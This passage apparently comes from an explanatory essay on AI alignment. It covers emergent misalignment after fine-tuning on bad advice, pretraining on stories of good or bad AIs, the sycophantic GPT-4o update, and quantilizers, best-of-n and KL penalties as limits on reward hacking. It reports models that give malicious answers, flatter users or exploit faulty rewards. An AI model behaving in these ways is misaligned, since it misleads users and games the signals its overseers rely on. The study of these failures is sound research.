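The first half of the argument is stronger because it rests on a theorem. The second half shows that benchmarks reward guessing, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing in today's chatbots is caused by benchmarks. The remedy is still sensible, because a score that counts only right answers is a proxy that leaves out the damage done by wrong ones.

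### How bad examples change a model's character

Human text includes the words of liars and villains as well as honest people, and a model that predicts it well has to be able to write like any of them. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a little further training can make a model write like the worse ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on examples in which an assistant answered requests for code with insecure programs. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

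Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. When asked for ways to make money quickly, GPT-4o trained on bad advice about cars suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Training on good advice did not have this effect. Subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice.

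The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to separate the model's internal activity into features. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", had an especially strong effect. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned versions. When the researchers rewarded reasoning models for bad advice, the models' written reasoning sometimes included references to a "bad boy" persona.

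This resembles an inference about the author. Suppose only one author in a thousand is malicious, but a malicious author is ten times as likely as a careful one to give a particular bad answer. After three such answers, the author is about equally likely to be either kind. An author who is malicious about cars and kind about everything else would explain the answers just as well, but such people are presumably rare in human text. Fine-tuning doesn't literally calculate these odds, but the comparison suggests why fitting the new examples might change a model's behavior in general.

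In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues measured emergent misalignment in four openly available models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They trained each on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. Another AI model then judged between 16.7 and 35 per cent of the models' answers to eight unrelated open-ended questions to be misaligned. For models trained on harmless answers in the same fields, the figure was at most 0.42 per cent. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gives similar rates on a different set of 168 prompts, with 26.8 per cent after medical training, 34.5 per cent after finance and 27.3 per cent after sports.

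Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features responsible, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably produce misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did. Perhaps this is because a harmful answer from an assistant is stronger and more direct evidence of how an assistant answers than a story about a villain is.

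*Position* (2026), a sceptical paper on this kind of research, reports misaligned answers from models trained on harmless but unusual data. After training on aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88 per cent) counted as misaligned, and after training on scatological preferences the figure was 4.52 per cent. An earlier experiment with insecure code had given 4.01 per cent. Almost any unusual training data may therefore produce small rates of misalignment, but unusual data alone can't easily explain rates of 20 or 30 per cent. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, add that the rates depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-offs. They tested 8 models with 13 sets of training data and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently.

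The change is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

### Learning from stories about AI

When developers ask a model to write as an AI assistant, it can also draw on what people have written about AIs. Much of that writing describes AIs that deceive people or seize power. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, raised the possibility that such texts are self-fulfilling, because a model could learn from them that powerful AIs misbehave and then misbehave itself. It suggested filtering these texts out of the training data, though this might make the model less capable.

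In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One model received ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI by replacing roughly 9 per cent of the documents. Two more received ordinary text plus about 1 per cent artificial documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

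The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions and asked it to choose one as an AI assistant. The first group of questions came from articles, and the artificial documents described similar situations. The researchers had written no documents for the second group, which came from textbooks.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
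|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to questions that no training documents matched. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Removing discussion of AI helped, but adding stories about misbehaving AIs raised the rate of misaligned choices by only six points on the article questions and not at all on the others. After post-training, the model trained on the extra stories made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text.

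Good examples still made a difference after post-training. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Adding these documents only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit. Scores on seven tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points on average.

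The models were small, and Tice and colleagues trained only one of each kind because of the expense. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting in the world. Both groups of questions had the same format and came from the same AI model, so the textbook questions were not a wholly independent test. The good examples also did not protect the models against emergent misalignment. Even so, developers can evidently choose part of the pattern that a model will match, rather than accept whatever the web contains.

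### When people's approval becomes the objective

Post-training usually includes reinforcement learning, in which developers score a model's answers and make the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score comes from users' reactions, the model learns to please people, not just to match text, and the easiest way to please them may be to agree with them.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing a GPT-4o update that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, the company said it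 had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The tests before release had the same weakness. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users. This resembles Gao's worry about systems rewarded for the approval of human labellers. But OpenAI published no rates and had changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up data contributed.

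A controlled study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), suggests that flattery also affects how people treat each other. Participants read or took part in conversations with an AI about a personal conflict. Those who encountered a sycophantic AI were less willing to try to repair the conflict than those who encountered a non-sycophantic one, by 28 per cent when the chat was hypothetical and 10 per cent when it was live. The effect held when the researchers controlled for personality and attitudes to AI. These are stated intentions, and people may behave differently when they next see the other person.

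Sycophancy and imitation lead to different mistakes. A model that has learned a popular myth by imitation will tend to repeat it to anyone who asks in an ordinary way. A sycophantic model may confirm the myth to a believer and deny it to a sceptic. Better information about the world doesn't correct sycophancy, because the reward depends on what the user likes to hear.

### Whether imitation can preserve good character

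In 2018 Yudkowsky discussed proposals to build AI systems that closely imitate people. He thought it "a pretty huge ask" for an imitation to be faithful enough to keep qualities such as being smart and a good person, even in strange conditions like many copies working together as a vast bureaucracy.

After GPT-3 appeared, a critic replied that progress in language models had made this view look much worse. The critic thought inexact imitations of people would likely do useful work and broadly share people's common-sense views about what one should do. These imitations would probably also arrive well before any system that imitated people only as a means to some other end.

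The critic was right about much of this. Language models do useful work, and the harmlessly trained models in Vetter and colleagues' experiment almost never gave malicious answers, even though the questions invited them. Developers achieved this without perfectly copying a human mind.

But imitation alone didn't produce this good behaviour. Tice and colleagues' ordinary base model chose the misaligned action in nearly half of the article scenarios, and the models that Vetter and colleagues started from had already been through post-training. Human text contains many characters, good and bad, and developers have to select one. The selected character is also less stable than a good person's. Training on several thousand pieces of bad advice about cars can lead a model to recommend bank robbery, while few people would do so after copying out the same advice.

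Another participant pointed out that saying what one ought to do is different from doing it. People say that lying is wrong and also lie, and a faithful imitator would do both. Most of the experiments here measured written answers or choices between written options, so they can't establish how such models would act with real power. A defender of Yudkowsky's position added that good behaviour in systems too weak to be dangerous gives little assurance about stronger ones. This is a fair reason for caution, but it also makes the original claim hard to test in advance. None of these experiments tested many copies working together, and the critic had conceded that it was unclear whether good character would last in that setting.

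## Quantilizers: choosing at random from the better part of human behaviour

In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a compromise between imitating people and maximising a score. Her "quantilizer" takes the plans that people might write, ranks them by a proxy score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

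MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea with an AI whose only task is to make money on the stock market. If it maximises its profits, it might crash the market, because its instructions don't penalise that. A quantilizer would choose among the more profitable strategies that people use. People rarely crash the market, so the quantilizer would rarely do so either.

### The definition and the bound

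Let p(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, and U(a) its expected proxy score. Sort the actions from the highest U to the lowest, and go down the list until their probabilities add up to q. The quantilizer chooses each of these actions with probability

Q(a) = p(a)/q

and never chooses anything further down. (If the cut falls in the middle of an action or a group of tied actions, these get whatever probability is left.) With q = 1 this is pure imitation. As q shrinks towards zero, the quantilizer turns into a maximiser, though one that can choose only among actions the base distribution could produce.

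Designers can approximate a quantilizer without listing every plan if they can sample from the base distribution. For example, they can draw 10,000 plans, score them all, keep the best 1,000 and pick one of those at random, which is very nearly a quantilizer with q = 0.1. A tiny q requires many more samples, because finding even one plan in the top fraction q takes about 1/q draws.

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does in ways the proxy overlooks. It can be any function at all, provided it is never negative. Taylor's theorem is

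E_Q[c] ≤ E_p[c] / q

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of imitation. By construction, Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every action. Since c(a) isn't negative, multiplying both sides by it keeps the inequality, and summing over all actions gives E_Q[c] ≤ E_p[c]/q.

This is useful because the town doesn't need to know what it left out of the proxy. The same limit applies whether c stands for fish, the village downstream or something nobody has thought of. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The person taking it is very likely safe, even without inspecting any apples.

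The quantilizer also has the highest expected proxy score of any method that keeps expected harm within 1/q times that of imitation for every possible harm function c. If any action a had a probability above p(a)/q, a harm function concentrated entirely on that action would break the limit. Within these caps on probability, the expected proxy score is highest when the best actions get their maximum probability and the rest get zero, as in a quantilizer. The result assumes that designers know nothing about where the harm lies. If they do know, for instance that plans to clear the houses are bad, they can rule those plans out first.

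### A thousand plans

Suppose engineers are equally likely to write any of 1,000 flood plans. Of these, 899 are ordinary, each with a proxy score and a true value of 5. Another 100 are good, with 8 for both. The last is an exploit, a plan that takes advantage of a mistake in the proxy, and it has a proxy score of 10 but a true value of −100.

| Rule | Chance of the exploit | Average proxy score | Average true value |
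|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (q = 1) | 0.1% | 5.305 | 5.195 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 0.2% | 5.61 | 5.39 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1% | 8.02 | 6.92 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10% | 8.2 | −2.8 |
| Maximiser | 100% | 10 | −100 |

At q = 0.1, the system picks at random from the exploit and 99 plans worth 8 each, for an average of (99 × 8 − 100)/100 = 6.92. At q = 0.01, it picks from the exploit and only nine of those plans, and the average falls to (9 × 8 − 100)/10 = −2.8.

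If the exploit does 100 units of harm and the other plans do none, imitation has an expected harm of 100/1,000 = 0.1. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected harm of 100/100 = 1.0, ten times as much, so the theorem's limit can't be tightened. Expected harm falls below the limit only when some of the harmful plans rank too low for the quantilizer to choose them, and an exploit by its nature ranks high.

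### How small q should be

The table suggests a q of about 0.1, but we can tell this only from the column for true value. The town would see only the proxy scores, which keep improving as q shrinks and are best for the maximiser.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's theorem in a form that shows what is missing. Let k be an upper limit on the average amount by which the proxy overstates the value of what people do. If the proxy never understates anything, then

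true value of the quantilizer ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q

In the example, the proxy overstates the exploit's value by 110, so the average overstatement over the 1,000 plans is k = 0.11. At q = 0.1 the formula gives 8.02 − 1.1 = 6.92, the figure in the table.

Choosing q well therefore requires a good estimate of k, which may depend almost entirely on very rare plans. If the exploit's true value were −1,000, the proxy scores would not change, but the quantilizer with q = 0.1 would average −2.08. Imitation, at 4.295, would then beat every quantilizer. A town that checked 1,000 randomly drawn plans would have a 37 per cent chance of missing the exploit and so concluding that k is zero.

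The formula also needs the hidden effects to be one-sided. Carey showed that if hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits are not, either imitation or outright maximising has a better guarantee than anything in between. If both are unlimited, only imitation has a guarantee at all. This is because large hidden benefits can cancel large hidden harms in the average over what people do, and a quantilizer may keep the harms while losing the benefits. Even a routine road closure might prevent one fatal accident and cause another without its planners knowing. MIRI lists this problem among the known weaknesses of quantilizers when ordinary actions tend to turn out either very well or very badly.

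### Where the protection runs out

The theorem only limits a quantilizer's risk relative to its base distribution, so it gives little protection if the base distribution is dangerous. If one engineer in twenty would put the pumping station where the first flood will submerge it, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 might do so half the time. Language models are the obvious source of a base distribution, but the one that Tice and colleagues pretrained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action in 45 per cent of one group of scenarios. With q = 0.1, the theorem's upper bound on that rate would be 450 per cent, which is no limit at all.

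A base distribution that isn't based on human behaviour provides even less restraint. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers among the decision rules it analyses, with a base distribution that gives every available option the same probability. Because this distribution doesn't reflect human habits, the quantilizer can't inherit any restraint from them.

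Retraining weakens the bound too. Suppose the town uses a quantilizer with q = 0.1 for some years, trains a new base distribution on the plans the quantilizer wrote, and quantilizes that one at q = 0.1. The two factors of ten multiply, so the exploit makes up a tenth of the second quantilizer's choices, as it would if the town had set q = 0.01 at the start.

Much the same happens within a single long task. Suppose the task involves ten yearly decisions, each with one option that people choose a tenth of the time and that gets the best proxy score. A person would choose that option ten years running about once in ten billion attempts. A system that quantilizes each year's decision separately at q = 0.1 does it every time, so the limit on harm rises from a factor of 10 to a factor of 10¹⁰.

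Quantilizing the whole ten-year plan at once keeps the factor at 10, but it leaves much less room for selection. If that selection is spread evenly over the years, it is like choosing from the top 79 per cent each year, since 0.79 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.1.

How dangerous separate quantilizing is depends on how harms combine. If the total harm is the sum of each year's harm, and one year's choice doesn't affect the next year's situation, the factor stays at 10 however many years there are. The danger comes from choices that are harmful in combination. Taylor's example is a program that buys or sells one share every minute, while another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and finally runs the record as software. Each trade is ordinary, but together they could encode a malicious program. Although this example is far-fetched, ordinary projects also consist of steps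 that are harmless individually but not together.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* works out the theory for tasks with many steps, assuming that the hidden harm is a penalty added at each step. It applies quantilization to a whole policy, meaning a rule for what to do in every situation. An algorithm can find the right policy in polynomial time, so the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. However, this result applies only to a known environment with a finite number of states, and the assumption about penalties excludes cases like the share-trading program.

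Quantilizers are also less useful when good plans are rare. As with guided diffusion, a quantilizer can't propose a plan that no engineer would ever write, and it will seldom propose a very rare one. If one engineer in a million would think of the upstream storage basin, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 proposes it at most once in 100,000 attempts. To propose it reliably, q would have to be about one in a million, and the theorem's bound on harm would then be a million times the harm of imitation. This puts numbers on Gao's objection about quality and typicality. A quantilizer seems a reasonable choice when a plan at the level of the best tenth of engineers is good enough, but it won't help a town whose only good options are ones that people almost never consider.

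### Randomness against false rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) approaches the same idea through a different problem, an agent whose reward signal is sometimes wrong. It gives the example of a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. In a real case, an agent playing a boat-racing game circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race.

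They first proved that without some limit on how rewards can be wrong, no agent can do well in every case. If the robot bakes cakes instead of standing in the shower, the cake reward might be the false one. They then assumed that only a few states of the world give false rewards, that true rewards are plentiful, and that the agent can go anywhere and stay there. Even then, in some cases an ordinary agent loses nearly all the reward it could have had. So does a more careful agent that treats its reward only as evidence about the true one, because it can't tell which states give false rewards.

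Their quantilizing agent does much better. It visits every state, notes those with an observed reward of at least δ on a scale from 0 to 1, picks one of them at random and stays there. Suppose m of the N states give false rewards. "Plentiful" means that at least a share 1 − δ of all states reach the threshold, so the chance of picking a false one is at most m/((1 − δ)N). Otherwise the agent gets a true reward of at least δ. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(m/N), and with it

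average loss ≤ 1 − (1 − √(m/N))²

If one state in a thousand is false, the loss is at most about 0.06, while the other two agents can lose almost everything.

This result is impressive, but it depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that the agent can try every state, which is possible in a computer game but not on a river. The base distribution is also uniform over states and includes no human examples. The method also fails if applied carelessly to plans instead of states. If a hundred different routes lead to the shower, the hundred best-scoring plans may all end there, and choosing among them at random doesn't help. Everitt and colleagues describe a version that requires the candidate plans to draw their rewards from different states, but they consider it unsuitable for practical use.

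They were more hopeful about the boat race. Going in circles scored only about 20 per cent more than winning, so a quantilizing agent could probably accept the lower score and choose among many ways to win.

### Quantilizers trained on human play

Two years later Carey tried the method with human demonstrations. He changed three standard test environments so that the reward given to the system differed from the one he cared about:

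- In the first, a car has to get out of a valley quickly. The proxy was how far to the right it was, and he recorded 901 attempts by a human player.
- In the second, a one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling. The proxy was how far it leaned forward, and there were 3,835 recordings.
- The third was a pinball game with 380 recordings. The proxy was the game's own score, which a player can run up by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The true reward subtracted a penalty for doing so.

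To make a quantilizer, he kept the recordings with the best proxy scores and trained a neural network to imitate them. He compared this network with one that imitated all the recordings and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy.

The maximisers did badly in all three environments. The car sat on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers beat them every time, but only the hopping-robot quantilizer with q = 0.01 was clearly better than plain imitation. In the other two environments, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation. The claim in Carey's abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too generous.

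Oddly, pinball was the only environment in which the theorem applied, because its proxy could overstate the true reward but never understate it. Carey points out that the theorem ignores two sources of error. The designer has a sample of human behaviour instead of the full distribution, and the trained network only approximates a quantilizer. The sample's size was probably a serious problem in pinball, where the top 1 per cent of the recordings is about four games.

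So it's hard to conclude much from these results except that imitating good demonstrations is safer than maximising a bad proxy, which few people would have doubted. The second source of error matters more for the future. A network trained on the best tenth of human behaviour may do things that no human in the sample did, and then p(a)/q no longer limits how likely it is to take a given action. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one of the people behind a proposal for risk-averse AI said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build. That is a little harsh on the version that samples and ranks, which anyone with a language model and a scorer can run today, although a language model is at best a rough approximation of the people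 it learned from.

### Best-of-n in language models

Developers already use best-of-n, a close relative of the quantilizer. They have a model write n answers and keep the one scored highest by a reward model, a network trained to predict people's preferences. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the n draws, so its probability of being chosen is at most n times its probability in the base distribution. Taylor's proof therefore also works for best-of-n, with n in place of 1/q.

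For the same limit on harm, best-of-n gives a lower average true value than a quantilizer. With ten draws from the 1,000 flood plans, best-of-n chooses the exploit 1 per cent of the time, as does a quantilizer at q = 0.1. But about a third of the time the ten draws contain only ordinary plans, and the average true value is 5.89, compared with 6.92 for the quantilizer.

Experiments with language models show the expected rise and fall as n grows. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which a quarter of the preference labels were noise, about how much people disagree in practice. Results got worse once n went above 16. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers deliberately corrupted a reward model's highest scores, and the true reward of the chosen answers eventually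 fell as n grew. Even when the reward model was wrong only about the top 5 per cent of 60,000 answers, a rule that hedged instead of always taking the top answer got about 10 per cent more true reward once n reached roughly 50. The "true" reward in experiments like these is usually another model's score, so the experiments can't reveal mistakes that both models share.

A result from robotics is less encouraging. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, with a scorer choosing among candidate actions. As the number of candidates grew, the scorer more often chose actions it had scored too highly. The researchers tried picking at random from 75 candidates, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be picked, on 60 cases with ten runs each. They call the improvement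 modest. No single degree of randomness was best both for completing tasks safely and for avoiding violations under every kind of scoring error. This rule differs from a quantilizer, which would give every candidate in the top fraction the same chance of being picked.

Some researchers instead work on improving the scorer, which would also help. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-n without retraining the reward model, and mentions evidence that combining several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. It also describes an earlier method whose proof of optimality assumes that the reward model is close to the truth on average for answers drawn from the base model. This assumption is much like assuming a small k. Developers can check the average on ordinary answers, but, as with the town's 1,000 plans, the check may miss the rare answer that matters.

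### Aiming at a target instead of a maximum

Quantilizers are one way to make precise the older idea of satisficing, which means looking for something good enough instead of the best. The simplest satisficer accepts any action whose expected score passes a threshold. One objection is that building a powerful maximiser is an excellent way to pass a threshold. MIRI answers that people rarely hand their decisions to such a machine, so a quantilizer that has learned from people would rarely do so either. A plain satisficer lacks this protection, and even if its goal is only to be very sure of having 50 working pumps, it might lock out anyone who could switch one off.

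Jobst Heitzig and colleagues developed a more careful target-seeking agent in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024). The agent receives several measures and a region where their expected totals should fall. The town might ask for expected damage between two and three million euros a year and expected spending between five and six million. Many policies will usually satisfy this, and the agent chooses among them using further performance and safety criteria. It never adds the measures into one score. Heitzig and colleagues consider this an advantage over quantilizers, because they think a single score is too restrictive for many uses.

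Such an agent doesn't need a base distribution, so it could propose the upstream basin. It also has no equivalent of Taylor's theorem to rely on when a measure is wrong. Suppose the town asks for an expected proxy score of exactly 8 from the 1,000 plans. Picking one of the good plans achieves this with a true value of 8, which is better than any quantilizer can do. Choosing the exploit 60 per cent of the time and an ordinary plan otherwise also achieves it, since 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8, but its expected true value is −58. A safety criterion that favours predictable scores would rate the good plan above this mixture. If the exploit scored 8 instead of 10, the criterion would rate the exploit and the good plan equally.

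## Maximising reward while staying close to an imitator

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning commonly use a softer compromise than the quantilizer. They start from a base model that imitates human text and train it to maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. A number, β, sets the size of the penalty. The model remains an imitator when β is very large and becomes a maximiser as β shrinks towards zero.

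### How the penalty works

The penalty is a multiple of the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). If the base model gives text x the probability p(x) and the trained model gives it π(x), then

D(π‖p) = Σ π(x) · log(π(x)/p(x))

with the sum running over all possible texts. The logarithm measures how much likelier the trained model is to write a given text, and the sum averages this over what the trained model writes. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero if the two models agree on every text and positive otherwise. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes every plan it keeps ten times as likely, so it has moved log 10, or 2.30 nats.

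The order of the two distributions matters. D(π‖p) is infinite if the trained model ever writes something to which the base model gives zero probability, but it increases only moderately if the trained model drops things the base model writes. The quantilizer never writes most of the plans of the engineers it learned from, so D(p‖π) would be infinite for it.

Training tries to maximise

J(π) = E_π[r(x)] − β · D(π‖p)

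where r(x) is the reward for text x. To find the best π, define a target distribution

π\*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β log(π\*(x)/p(x)) + β log Z. If we substitute this into J, the base probabilities cancel and leave

J(π) = β log Z − β · D(π‖π\*)

The first term is the same for every π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the solution. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this short proof, which goes back to older work on control.

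The ideal trained model multiplies each text's base probability by exp(r(x)/β) and rescales. One extra point of reward multiplies a text's probability relative to the others by 2.7 at β = 1 and by 1.3 at β = 4. The formula has the same form as the one for guided diffusion, with the logarithm of the classifier's probability as the reward and 1/β as the guidance weight, so Gao's objection about trading quality for typicality also applies here.

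### Reward as evidence

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) offers another way to understand the formula. Bayesian inference starts with prior probabilities, multiplies each by how well it fits the evidence, and rescales. The base model is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) measures how well a text fits the evidence, and π\* is the updated distribution. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β = 1. Then π\* is the distribution of texts the base model would write given that the text turns out inoffensive. For a strict rule such as "never swear", exp(r(x)/β) is 1 for clean texts and 0 for the rest, and developers can apply the rule without training by discarding each text that swears and drawing another.

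This reading explains why a penalty is useful even when the reward is perfect. Without one, the best policy writes only the highest-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they cite signs of it in translation, summarisation and dialogue, where models trained on reward alone became less fluent and more repetitive. They conclude that the success of reinforcement learning with the penalty comes mostly from fitting a target distribution, because methods that do this without reinforcement learning get comparable results, while reinforcement learning without the penalty degenerates.

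That seems right as an account of fluency and variety. But treating the reward as evidence doesn't make it reliable, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their argument takes the reward model as given. The human judgements behind such models are noisy. In two projects that Korbak and colleagues cite, labellers agreed with each other only 68 and 72 per cent of the time.

### A short distance can still be dangerous

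Take the 1,000 flood plans again, one of which is an exploit with the highest proxy score and a true value of −100. The formula for π\* gives these results:

| Rule | Distance from imitation | Chance of the exploit | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0 nats | 0.1% | 5.31 | 5.20 |
| Penalty, β = 4 | 0.04 nats | 0.3% | 5.59 | 5.24 |
| Penalty, β = 2 | 0.21 nats | 0.9% | 6.03 | 5.05 |
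| Penalty, β = 1 | 1.10 nats | 4.9% | 7.21 | 1.87 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 2.30 nats | 1% | 8.02 | 6.92 |

At β = 1, the trained model is less than half as far from the imitator as the quantilizer is, yet it does much worse. The exploit scores five points more than an ordinary plan, so training at β = 1 multiplies its odds relative to that plan by about 148. The exploit's probability grows almost fiftyfold, while the quantilizer can't make any plan more than ten times as likely. No value of β raises the average true value above about 5.24, which is barely better than imitation.

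This is because KL divergence is an average and doesn't cap how much the probability of any one plan can grow. Raising one plan's probability from one in a thousand to one in twenty, and reducing all the others proportionally, gives a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. The increase can be much larger for rarer events. If the base model would cause some disaster once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes it at most once in 100,000. Another policy with the same KL divergence from the base model, 2.30 nats, could cause it about one time in five.

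How badly the penalty performs depends on the example's numbers. If the exploit's proxy score were 8.5 instead of 10, the penalised model at β = 1 would average about 5.9, while a quantilizer that had moved equally far would average about 5.5. The penalised model does better here because its soft weighting shifts probability steadily towards better plans, and the exploit's score is close to those of the good plans. The penalty performs worst when a few bad outputs score far above everything else.

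### Measuring the rise and fall

The first careful measurements came from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements the researchers needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and measured how the gold model's scores changed.

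The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves were

- best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to the starting level at twice that distance, which means four times the divergence. Best-of-n moves log n − (n − 1)/n nats, so taking the best of 1,000 answers moves about 6 nats. Gao and colleagues chose their formula with data up to that point and then checked it on 60,000 answers, about 10 nats, where it still held.

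Larger reward models and more data raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence.

The penalty let the model reach a higher proxy score for a given divergence, but it didn't improve the gold score at that divergence. In effect it only stopped training earlier, and the researchers left it out of their other experiments. They warned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so the same number of nats doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation for both methods.

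These results all came from models in the GPT-3 family, but later work found the same general shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same reinforcement-learning curve to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If a method learns from M comparisons and moves at most K nats, they prove that

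gain in average true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2sM)})

where s is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit, so moving further is pointless once K exceeds the logarithm of the data. Even with s = 1, it takes about 11,000 comparisons to make use of 10 nats, and about 240 million to make use of 20.

In the experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and the square root of log M explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. This result helps in choosing K, but it limits only the gain, and a plan as bad as the exploit is unlikely when every reward comes from one bell curve.

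### When errors have heavy tails

How much a KL limit protects against a faulty reward depends on how often the reward is very wrong. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx). If X is heavy-tailed, extreme errors are rare but can still be too common for a KL limit to protect against them.

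They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the base model but produces extreme scores slightly more often. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. A policy can then add at least 10 points to the average by raising the chance of a reward above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand, with a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats. Adding the same 10 points with rewards above a million requires only 0.0003 nats. If the chance fell off as e^(−t) instead, the first change would require about 10 nats, and using higher rewards wouldn't reduce that.

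If the true utility is light-tailed, a policy this close to the base model can be only slightly more useful than the base model, however high its reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The name is a little misleading, since in this theorem the developers end up with a model about as useful as the one they started with.

Under slightly stronger conditions, the problem also appears without KL divergence, if one keeps only outputs whose score passes a threshold and raises the threshold without limit. This amounts to a quantilizer with q shrinking to zero.

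If the error and the utility are instead both light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, then reducing β towards zero makes the expected true utility grow without limit.

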